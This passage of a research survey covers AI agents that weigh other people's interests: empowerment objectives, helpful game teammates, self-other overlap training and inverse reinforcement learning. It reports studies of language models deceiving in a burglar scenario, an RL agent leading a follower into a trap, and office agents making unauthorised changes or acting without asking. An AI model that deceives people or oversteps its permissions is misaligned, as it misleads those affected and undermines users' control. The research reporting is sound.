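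In some layouts the harm was accidental. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it there because moving it would not have helped the user. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which sometimes moves the box by luck. The bystander was no worse off than with an assistant that did nothing. The rates in the table therefore include both harm the assistant caused and help it didn't give, and they would probably be lower if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

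The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. Disempowerment was much more common in these layouts than in the main experiment, so the improvement may not be the same size in other layouts.

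An advantage of this kind of sum over a sum of estimated values is that bits are the same unit for everyone, so doubling the scale of one person's rewards doesn't change it. But a bit can matter more to one person than to another. A person choosing between two chairs has 1 bit, and so does a person who can either stay in a burning room or leave it. The designer still needs care weights to distinguish them, and Yang and colleagues concede that the method doesn't determine those weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each can take.

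### When to infer goals instead

Du and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how reliable goal inference must be to beat empowerment on average time. When goal inference used a short list of goals that included the right one, the person trapped in the centre arrived after 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with empowerment. A failed trial ran to the limit of 1,000 steps, so goal inference is faster on average only if it fails in fewer than about 0.2% of trials. If a person could recover from a wrong guess and arrive after 10 steps in all, goal inference could fail in up to about 30% of trials and still be faster.

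Preserving options should therefore work better than inferring goals when people's goals are numerous or unfamiliar and a wrong guess is hard to undo. Examples include a household robot that has just met the residents and a robot in a public corridor that sees each passer-by for a few seconds. Inferring goals should work better when the possible goals are few and known, when speed matters, or when what someone wants will reduce their options, as landing does.

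Empowerment falls when doors are blocked, keys go missing or rooms are locked, because these limit what people can do, but it does not fall when harm leaves people's abilities intact. In Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' garden experiment, the owner could still go everywhere after someone had walked across the garden, so an agent that protected only the owner's movements would have taken the short cut. It would have spared the garden only if it also took into account that the owner cares about it.

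An agent that protects others' empowerment does not need to know what they want, but it still needs to know what they can do. An agent that did not know about a cook's peanut allergy, for example, would overestimate the cook's options.

An assistant could also combine the two methods. It could act on its best guess of the person's goal while the person makes progress, and start clearing obstacles when the person stops. Du and colleagues left such hybrids to future work.

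## Tests with human players and language models

Most agents that consider others' interests have interacted only with simulated others. The few exceptions include Du and colleagues' copilot and Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant. Two projects from 2024 went further beyond gridworlds. Researchers at the Chinese games company Tencent trained agents to help a human teammate in a commercial game. Researchers at the software company AE Studio trained language models to process statements about themselves and about others more similarly.

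### What players want from a teammate

*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used *Honor of Kings*, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The program Wukong already played it as well as the top 1% of players, but its developers had trained it only to win. It would compete with a human teammate for a monster that yields resources, or leave the teammate to fight alone.

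The researchers asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals. Besides winning, the most popular goals were a high MVP score (a rating of the player's own performance), taking part in team fights, "highlights" such as killing several enemies in quick succession, and collecting resources. The MVP score got more votes than winning.

The human reward is based on the four personal goals and includes 1 point for killing an enemy hero, −1 for dying and 2 for a highlight. It takes players' values from a survey and uses the same goals and weights for everyone, so a player who cares only about resources gets the same kind of help as one who cares only about highlights.

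Gao and colleagues trained an agent on its own reward plus the human reward multiplied by a care weight. The agent followed its teammate around for the whole game, and its team won far less often. A good player earns much of the human reward without help, so the agent could receive a reward for standing nearby while its teammate killed two enemies.

### Subtracting what the player would have achieved anyway

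The positive human gain method tries to separate the agent's contribution from the player's, in two stages. In the first, the original agents play alongside a program that imitates human play, and neither side learns. A value network learns to predict the human reward, *V*₀(*s*), that the imitator will collect from each situation *s*. In the second stage the agent resumes learning, and the program compares the human reward actually collected from that point on, *G*_H, with the prediction:

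$$\Delta=G_H-V_0(s)$$

This difference is the human gain. Another network learns the average size of the positive gains in each situation, $\hat{\Delta}(s)$. The agent then becomes more or less likely to repeat an action according to:

$$A_{\text{own}}+\alpha\,\big(\Delta-\hat{\Delta}(s)\big)$$

*A*_own is the action's advantage for the team, or how much better it turned out than the agent predicted in that situation. α is the care weight, which the researchers set to 2. Half of the training matches included the imitator, and the other half had only agents, so that the agent would keep its ability to win.

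The baseline measures what a person achieves alongside the original agents, who are skilled but ignore the person. This is not quite what the person would achieve unaided. If the original agents used to take the player's monsters, an agent that leaves a monster alone produces a gain. Gao and colleagues show a match in which this happened, and the gain network assigned a positive value to the agent's restraint. The method can therefore count an agent as helping when it has only stopped harming the player.

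### What happens to harmful actions

According to Gao and colleagues, the agent learns to help only from actions with a positive gain, because a filter removes the rest. In their formulas and pseudocode, however, the filter applies only to the training of the gain network. The two versions treat harm differently. As an invented example, suppose the player would have collected 10 points with the original agents, and the agent has three equally likely actions. Two of them have positive gains, 6 and 2, which average 4.

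| Agent's action | Player's total | Gain | Signal without the filter | Signal with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the player | 16 | 6 | +2 | +2 |
| Share a resource | 12 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Take the player's monster | 7 | −3 | −7 | 0 |

Without the filter, the agent has a strong reason not to take the monster. With the filter, the player's loss has no effect on learning, while a small favour counts against the agent because it falls short of the average favour. The agent's choice then depends on whether taking the monster helps the team win.

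Another problem with the version without the filter is that the two numbers it subtracts, 10 and 4, are the same for all three actions. In policy-gradient learning, the family of methods that Gao and colleagues used, subtracting the same number for every action can change how noisy the updates are but not their average direction. In theory, the printed method should therefore push the agent the same way as adding the human reward, which failed. Either the program also applied the filter to the agent's policy, or the improvement came from steadier training and the limits that the learning algorithm places on each update. The researchers' released code may show which explanation is correct.

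### Thirty players

Gao and colleagues first ran 10,000 simulated games with each kind of agent. The agents trained on human gain helped the imitator with all four personal goals and won slightly less often than the original agents. The 30 players then each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates, sometimes the original ones and sometimes those trained to help. Half the players ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions from 193 to 320 milliseconds to bring them closer to a strong human's performance. The last two rows are players' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

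| Measure | Top 1%, original agents | Top 1%, helpful agents | Top 30%, original agents | Top 30%, helpful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation in team fights | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
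| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

The weaker players earned a higher average MVP score with the helpful agents than the stronger players did with the original agents. The helpful agents also benefited people unlike their training partner, an imitator that played like someone in the top 1%.

The helpful agents' teams probably do win slightly less often. If each player had the two kinds of teammate equally often, each percentage comes from 150 matches, and the helpful agents' teams won 8 fewer in one group and 6 fewer in the other. Differences that small could easily arise by chance, but the helpful agents' teams also won less often in the simulated games.

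Players clearly rated the helpful agents higher. Their ratings provide a check that gridworld experiments lack, because the people affected could say whether they were better off. However, the instructions may have exaggerated the difference. Players did not know which agents they had, but Gao and colleagues had told all of them that their teammates would help with their individual goals. The original agents did not do this, so they may have disappointed players. Losing also cost players little money, since a win earned a player an extra $2 and a drop of five percentage points in the win rate therefore cost about 10 cents a match.

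Raising the care weight α in simulation increased what the imitator achieved but reduced the number of wins. At very high settings, the team lost so often that the imitator's own MVP score fell. In craft-world, too much care did not hurt the agent it was meant to help. Gao and colleagues offer a partial remedy, in which the agent helps only when its estimate of the team's prospects is above a threshold. This resembles the sympathetic agent's changing weight.

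The method has the same general form as a considerate reward, but it mainly rewards help rather than penalising harm. It also considers only one teammate. The opponents want high scores too, yet the agent benefits when it helps its teammate kill them. That is how the game works, but a robot with the same objective in a shared building would have no reason to consider anyone except the person it serves.

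### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) argue that hand-coded mechanisms like the swap in Empathic DQN scale poorly, and they intervene inside the network instead. They were inspired by neuroscience research that compared people's brain responses to their own distress and to other people's. The responses overlapped more in unusually altruistic people and less in people with psychopathic traits.

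Their method runs a language model on two nearly identical prompts. One says that "you" intend to steal an object and asks which room you would recommend to yourself. The other says that Bob intends to steal it and asks which room you would recommend to Bob. At one chosen layer, the program records the activations, which are the numbers that the layer passes on, and calculates their mean squared difference:

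$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(a_k^{\text{self}}-a_k^{\text{other}}\big)^2$$

If a layer had only two activations, and they were 0.2 and 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.6 and 0.5 for the second, the loss would be (0.16 + 0.16)/2 = 0.16. Training adjusts the model to reduce this number.

The formula does not estimate how well off Bob is, what he could lose or how much his loss should count. The method therefore tests only whether a system that represents others more as it represents itself will treat them better, which is part of the idea behind the other designs.

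### An agent that stops reacting to its follower

The reinforcement learning test uses two agents and two landmarks, a real goal and a fake one that traps the red agent. Only the blue agent has information about which is which, so the red agent follows it. Carauleanu and colleagues trained one blue agent that earned extra reward when red was near the fake landmark, and it learned to lead red there before going to the goal. They trained another without that incentive, and it went straight to the goal.

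They then trained the deceptive agent for another 10,000 episodes with the overlap loss and kept the reward for deception. The "self" activations came from moments when red was too far away for blue to observe. For the "other" activations, the program edited the same observation to put red within range. A second term in the loss penalised blue for changing its velocity, to preserve its existing abilities. Afterwards, blue behaved much more like the honest agent than the deceptive one.

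The choice of observations suggests that blue may avoid deceiving red because it has learned to disregard red's presence, rather than out of empathy. The loss shrinks as blue's network responds less to whether red is nearby. Leading red into a trap requires blue to act differently when red is following, so an agent that behaves as if it were alone will go straight to the goal. This makes blue honest in this game, but a robot that responded as little to a cat would walk into it. Researchers could test which explanation is right by adding collisions that hurt red and checking whether blue still avoids them.

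The average overlap also identified which of the two original agents was deceptive, with 94% accuracy when it covered 100 to 500 episodes and 100% when it covered more. The same explanation fits this finding, since an honest agent has no reason to react to red and its activations should therefore differ less between the two observations.

### Two burglars in a house

To test language models, Carauleanu and colleagues adapted a story in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds an expensive object and another holds a cheap one. Both the model and Bob want to steal the expensive object, but only the model knows where it is, and Bob asks which room to try. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research with a burglar scenario, in which GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the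 wrong room, while an older model could not deceive even in simple situations.

The researchers trained models with 7, 27 and 78 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained each model five times with different random seeds and tested every trained version on 250 new examples. Each cell below gives the figure before and after training. The first four rows show the percentage of deceptive answers.

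| Test | Mistral, 7 billion | Gemma, 27 billion | CalmeRys, 78 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar story | 73.6 → 17.3 | 100 → 9.4 | 100 → 2.7 |
| Seven rewordings of it, average | 56.7 → 12.4 | 98.4 → 9.9 | 100 → 0.8 |
| Escape room | 98.8 → 59.2 | 98.8 → 6.6 | 100 → 0.5 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |
| Says correctly where Bob thinks an object is (%) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 95.2 |
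| General ability (MT-Bench score) | 7.26 → 7.30 | 8.81 → 8.40 | 8.96 → 8.50 |

The training greatly reduced deception, while adding a request for honesty to the prompt made almost no difference. In the two larger models, the effect of training carried over to stories that the researchers had not used in training, but the smallest model kept deceiving in the treasure hunt. All three models could still identify where Bob believed an object was, so the training had not simply erased the difference between Bob and the model.

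The effect on honesty may depend on Bob and the model wanting the same thing. A model that wants the expensive object would direct itself to the right room, so if it processes Bob's question in the same way, it would direct him there too. If Bob were looking for the cheap object, the same confusion could send him to the wrong room. The golden rule has the same weakness. Researchers could test for this by changing one line of the story so that Bob wants the cheap object.

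The story is also an odd test of concern for others. A model that tells Bob the truth helps him steal the expensive object, and the score doesn't count the owner's loss.

For Gemma, the average difference between activations did not fall across the layers that the researchers had planned to check, so they looked at the model's attention layers instead and found a fall from 11 to 7.67. The evidence that more overlap caused Gemma's honesty is therefore weaker than for the other two models. Mistral's deception rate before training differs by more than 20 points between two versions of the paper. The abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* on the NeurIPS website gives a drop from 95.2% to 15.9%.

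### Criticism and later work

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, call the method "primarily intuition-driven" and point out that it relies on correctly locating a model's representations of itself and of others. Both tests illustrate the problem. The researchers chose the prompts and the layer in one test and the edited observations in the other, and each choice amounts to a guess about where the difference between self and other lies.

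A model also needs that difference for ordinary work. If a user asks an assistant to book a dentist's appointment, it should book one for the user, not for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues expect larger experiments with language models to include a term that protects such abilities, like the velocity term for the blue agent. But deception depends on some of the same abilities, since a liar has to keep track of what the other person believes.

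Kuhn and colleagues used a gridworld to study an earlier step, recognising which parts of the environment are agents. Their system starts with a network trained to collect food and adjusts it until it can predict what happens in a different game, in which an agent walks to one edge of a 15×15 grid while a decoy moves at random. After 35 episodes, the system imitated the agent far better than a random walk would, without being told which object to watch. It infers how the agent acts but gives no weight to the agent's interests, which the researchers leave to future work.

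*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) trains models over several turns of dialogue and compares five measures of deception with human judgements. The best measure, "belief misalignment", had a correlation of 0.788 with people's ratings, compared with 0.609 for a simple count of falsehoods. Counting wrong rooms in the burglar story is closer to counting falsehoods, so it could miss a model that misleads Bob without naming the wrong room.

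### Language-model agents and the people around them

Recent language models may already be able to make some of the estimates that had to be built by hand into earlier designs. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, found that recent models matched people at working out what others know and believe, whereas models released before mid-2025 failed all the tasks. The models that Carauleanu and colleagues trained belong to the older group, so the overlap experiments may be weak evidence about current ones. Ackerman also found that models which reason step by step readily used strategic deception, which combines an accurate estimate with a care weight of zero or close to it. Hypothetical Minds, an agent described in the survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), similarly predicts others' strategies to improve its own.

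Agents that send emails, run commands and manage files affect many people besides their user. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that such agents lack an explicit "stakeholder model", a consistent representation of whom they serve, who else their actions might affect and what they owe to each. Without one, an agent cannot determine whose values to include in the sum that the earlier designs use.

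*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents do more than the user asked. Its test set, SABench, contains 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting, and the agent could overstep by also sending new invitations to people at other companies. A program compares every change the agent makes with a list of permitted changes.

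Across 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs, and in 7.6% of runs such a change was visible to outsiders. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Agents had the most trouble with ambiguous requests. They were instructed to ask when a request was unclear, but acted without asking in 38.8% of runs with such requests.

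These figures show that agents impose on uninvolved people during ordinary work, but not whether the agents foresaw it. SABench measures whether an agent stays within its permissions rather than whether it causes harm. A needless comment on an internal ticket and an email to the wrong customer each count as a breach, and an agent can pass without considering anyone else. *The Helpful Agent Problem* penalizes harm to an absent team, so it comes closer to testing whether agents consider the people they affect.

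A more direct test would be to ask an agent to predict how an action will affect each person, then compare the prediction with what those people report afterwards. The agent's own account of its motives would be a poor substitute. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents moved towards each other's positions about as much as pairs of people did, but the responsibility an agent claimed was only weakly related to how it had compromised. To learn whether an agent weighs a bystander's loss, researchers would have to vary the size of the loss and see whether the agent acts differently.

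## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about another's values

The sympathetic agent and EMOTE both work out what another agent wants by watching what it does. Some of their errors, such as inferring that the ghost dislikes taking steps, may have come from too little data or poorly trained networks. But more data and better training would not remove every limit on this inference, because different reward functions can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

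### One walk, several explanations

Suppose a person starts each day in room A, walks to room B and stays there. They may like B or want to get away from A. A third room, C, is always locked, so an observer never finds out whether they would have gone there instead.

| Explanation | Reward per step in A | Reward per step in B | Reward per step in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attracts the person | 0 | 1 | 0 |
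| A repels the person | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| The person would like C best | 0 | 1 | 2 |

All three explanations predict the same walk, but they differ on whether a robot that needs room B would harm the person by unlocking C and moving them there permanently. With γ = 0.9, the person would lose 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 if B attracts them, lose nothing if A repels them, and gain 10 if they like C best.

Ng and Russell described this ambiguity in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), one of the first papers on the technique. A reward function explains a policy π if no other action would have been better in any state:

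$$Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))\ge Q^{\pi}(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

Because these conditions are inequalities, many reward functions usually satisfy them. A reward of zero everywhere always does, since every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This preference for a wide margin is a convention and adds no evidence about the person.

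### Which differences matter

Some of the ambiguity makes no difference to what a person would choose. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They do so if one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes. An observer may multiply all rewards by a positive number, or shift reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. The remaining change is potential shaping, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ to each state and adds the difference between states to the reward:

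$$R_2(s,a,s')=R_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose a corridor connects A and B, arriving at B is worth 10, and nothing else is rewarded. Let Φ be 10 in the corridor and 0 elsewhere. In the new reward function, entering the corridor from A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and arriving at B is worth 10 − 10 = 0. The whole walk is worth 9 to a person in A under both the original and new reward functions.

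An assistant that plans the person's route would choose the same route under either function, but an agent that tries to avoid harming the person may act differently. The original function gives the person a value of 9 in A and 10 in the corridor, while the shaped function gives 9 in A and 0 in the corridor. A considerate agent, which scores the state it leaves behind, would therefore prefer to leave the person in the corridor under the original function and in A under the shaped one. An agent that adds up the inferred rewards step by step, with a constant care weight, avoids this problem because the shaping terms cancel over a long enough run.

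### Wants and mistakes

So far, the observer has known that the person chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who does not know this. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). Even if it knows this policy perfectly, it cannot rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner would produce the same policy.

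One construction reverses everything the person wants. Define the negated planner −*p* as the one that does with any reward what *p* would do with its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then negate the reward as well:

$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)=\pi$$

In the example of the two rooms, the observer cannot distinguish between these people:

| How the person chooses | Reward in A | Reward in B | Behaviour |
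|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the room with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | walks to B |
| Picks the room with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | walks to B |
| Walks to B whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | walks to B |

Unlocking room C would help to show whether B attracts the person or A repels them, but not whether the person is trying to pick the best room or the worst. In any building, a person who always picks the best room behaves exactly like one who has the opposite rewards and always picks the worst.

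Armstrong and Mindermann show how large the possible damage is by applying an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the gap between what a person gets and the best they could have got. For any policy an agent follows on the person's behalf, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst regret possible. Every reward function fits the behaviour, so the observer cannot rule out that this one is the person's.

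Preferring simpler theories does not rule out the idea that someone consistently pursues what they hate, absurd as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Negating both adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Explanations without any real preferences are even simpler, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these add almost nothing to it.

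A realistic explanation of someone's behaviour is probably longer, because it must specify which choices are mistakes and how serious each one is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that realistic explanations are longer as a conjecture, supported by mostly qualitative arguments. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation is the shortest.

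People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about preferences and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone, and that a machine will need some too. Existing methods already make such assumptions. The sympathetic agent assumes that the other agent likes what it often chooses, which rules out the negated explanation. EMOTE also assumes that the other agent's tastes are analogous to the learning agent's own. The accuracy of the inferred rewards depends on whether these assumptions are true.

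### When the wrong model does no harm

Most inverse reinforcement learning relies on one of three models of choice. In the first, the person always takes the best action. In the second, called maximal causal entropy, the person collects reward while keeping their actions as varied as possible. The third, Boltzmann rationality, is the formula the sympathetic agent uses to predict actions, with each Q-value multiplied by a number β. The larger β is, the more reliably the person picks the better action. Real people fit none of these models exactly, so all three are misspecified to some degree.

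Skalse and Abate found a general test for when this does no harm. Let *f* be the assumed model and *g* the way the person really chooses. The observer looks for a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under *f*. Provided that *f* would give an acceptable answer if it were correct, using it for a person who follows *g* is harmless exactly when

$$g(R)=f(t(R))$$

for some change *t* that preserves what the observer needs to know, such as the ranking of policies. In other words, the person must behave as the model predicts for somebody with equivalent rewards.

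Suppose a person has a β of 2 and the observer assumes 1. The person behaves just like someone with a β of 1 and doubled rewards, so the observer infers rewards that are twice too large. The ranking of policies is unchanged, so the test does not detect the error. But an agent that adds these rewards to its own will give the person double weight because they choose more consistently than it assumed. It will likewise give too little weight to someone who chooses erratically, even though a frightened or confused person may do so when a great deal is at stake.

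Short-sightedness can lead an observer into a more serious error. In *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a simulated person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one is beyond that range. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward cannot be much smaller than the distant one. In tests on random environments and a simulated car, assuming the wrong model impaired the inference far more than the irrationality did. When the observer knew the kind of irrationality, the irrationality sometimes even improved the inference.

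An observer can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. For example, if a short cook never takes the salt from the top shelf, a robot that thinks the cook can reach it will infer that the cook does not want salt. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors, which can be catastrophic.

### How much a small error matters

The test above sorts errors into harmless and harmful but does not measure how large they are. To measure this, Skalse and Abate (2024) defined a distance between reward functions in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They remove the differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, scale both functions to the same size and halve the remaining difference between them. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies alike and 1 if one is the negative of the other. They concluded that a very mild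 misspecification can produce a very large error in the reward that inverse reinforcement learning infers.

If a person has two options with Q-values of 0.01 and 0, and β is 1, they choose the better one 50.25% of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.75%, the observer infers that they prefer the other option, and the distance between the inferred and true values jumps from 0 to 1. A mistake about such a weak preference would usually do little damage. However, a person who chooses almost at random might instead have strong preferences that they act on unreliably, and the observer cannot tell which is the case from their choices alone.

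Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although their first result was similarly negative. They assumed that a single set of reward parameters, θ\*, fits a person best, and asked how far the observer's estimate, θ̃, could be from it. They showed that, for any environment with continuous actions, such as how far to press a pedal, and any set of observed actions, a person could differ arbitrarily little from the observer's model and still mislead the observer badly. The squared error of the estimate would be more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of parameters.

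The person in this construction departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, like a driver with a special fondness for pressing the pedal 41.3% of the way but not 41.2%. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they proved that the average squared error is limited:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{\kappa}\,D$$

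*D* measures how much the person's choices and the model's predictions differ, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is 0 when the model is perfect. The number κ comes from the condition that both the person's choices and the model must meet, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though the condition sounds natural.

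The bound means that a better model of people leads to a better guarantee, although the observer has to cut *D* to a quarter to halve the guaranteed error. For a short-sighted person with discount factor γ\*, when the observer assumes γ̃, they also derived a limit on *D* itself:

$$D\le\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

With |*A*| = 5 possible actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.899, the limit on the divergence is 0.99. A model that gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The limit therefore falls to zero as the discount factors converge, but it is too loose to guarantee much when they differ by a realistic amount.

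The experimental results were better than the formula suggested. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal with a larger reward, which the observer had to infer. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some of the simulated people underestimated this risk, and others were short-sighted. In both cases, small errors in the observer's model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in *Lunar Lander*, where the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from players who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning.

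Hong and colleagues then collected *Lunar Lander* games from ten people and trained a program to imitate the players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved as the researchers mixed more of this imitated behaviour into its model.

The results of these tests are encouraging for common human biases, but each test had only one unknown number, and the researchers had assumed away the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described. To protect a neighbour, an agent must infer rewards for many things at once. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions can have similar parameters yet rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their bound when its condition fails could unknowingly make catastrophically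 bad inferences.

### Teammates with hidden goals

Inferring people's values from their behaviour becomes harder when those people are also guessing what the others want. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) simulated a search-and-rescue team in which an explorer searches for victims, a medic treats them, and both must be present to evacuate one. An observer sees 16 episodes of 25 steps and infers each member's rewards. To do this, it must assume what each member believes the other wants. It takes this assumption from a list of possible profiles and updates it while watching.

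The researchers chose the true rewards, so they could check the answers. This table shows some of the weights, which add up to about 1 for each team member.

| Source of reward | True weight | Observer knows the teammate's rewards | List includes the true profile | List lacks the true profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic: evacuating a victim | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Medic: treating a victim | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
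| Medic: waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Explorer: evacuating a victim | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Explorer: searching | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Explorer: answering a call for help | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The weights never settled when the observer always assumed that each member believed the other's goals were the opposite of what they really were. Wu and colleagues concluded that the choice of profiles matters most. However, including the opposite goals in a list with other profiles did not cause this failure, because the observer soon judged them improbable.

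The paper also overstates how well its method recovers the rewards. The medic waits because evacuation requires two team members, but the observer always concluded that the medic values waiting about as much as saving people. The weight it inferred for the explorer's interest in answering calls ranged from 0.01 to 0.62, and the worst underestimate came when the observer knew the teammate's rewards exactly. Yet all these weights reproduced the team's behaviour fairly well, so an observer can predict a person well and still misjudge what they care about. For the explorer, the total difference in how often the relevant events occurred was between 1.3 and 3.1, compared with 2.3 for the true rewards in a fresh simulation and 14.8 for the opposite ones.

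### Helpful, selfish or spiteful

A person's behaviour may also reflect their feelings about others. In the 2026 conference paper *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the reward that drives agent *i* as its own reward plus a share of everyone else's:

$$R_i=r_i+\frac{\lambda_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}r_k$$

Here *n* is the size of the group and λ is the agent's altruism, which works like a care weight on the others' average reward. When λ is −1, a drop in the others' average reward counts as much for the agent as an equal rise in its own reward.

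Suppose a chef acts as if blocking the cooking pot were worth 2. The chef may simply like standing there. Alternatively, standing there may be worth only 1, and the chef may gain another 1 from spite, because the partner loses 2 and the chef has an altruism of −0.5 towards them. Observing the chef with only this partner cannot distinguish the two explanations. If the chef then works with someone who does not need the pot, blocking it is still worth 2 to a chef who simply likes the spot, but only 1 to a spiteful one.

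Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that this idea works in general. An observer can identify every altruism level exactly, and every agent's own rewards up to a constant, if each agent appears in two groups that lead to sufficiently different situations and everyone's behaviour is in the kind of equilibrium assumed in the proof. In a two-player game, three agents are enough, because each belongs to two of the three possible pairs.

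The researchers tested this in randomly generated games with 512 states, with three of four agents playing at a time. An error of 1 matches random guessing. With the same amount of data, their best method had an error of 0.024 in estimating altruism when it saw several groups and 0.352 when it saw only one. Two existing methods, which use a single group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

In a simulated kitchen, two of three chefs worked each shift. All three were slightly spiteful, with altruism between −0.25 and 0. From 1,000 recorded games, the best method inferred the chefs' own rewards with an error of 0.016, compared with 0.225 when it had data from only one pair. A program then took one chef's place and used the inferred rewards to help the other. When the data came from several pairs, the partner fared almost as well as if the program had been given the true rewards. With one of the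 older methods, making the program more altruistic did not benefit the partner and sometimes made things worse, because the inferred rewards were wrong.

The simulated chefs fit the formula perfectly because they know each other's rewards and each is equally altruistic towards everyone. A person who likes one colleague and resents another would violate the assumption of equal altruism that makes the comparison between groups informative.

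### Onions on a bridge

When researchers estimate a person's values, they have no true reward function to check the estimate against. For *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), Oliveira, Li and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. Each played a cooking game beside a computer-controlled chef who had to go further for onions. Players could put onions for the chef on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left less time for their own soups. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup, and White participants shared 0.14.

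The researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning separately to each group's play. The weight on the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. It was 1 for an agent trained only on examples of sharing and 0 for one trained only on examples without sharing. The researchers then reused these weights in a different task, where an agent could give money to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino group's weights donated more.

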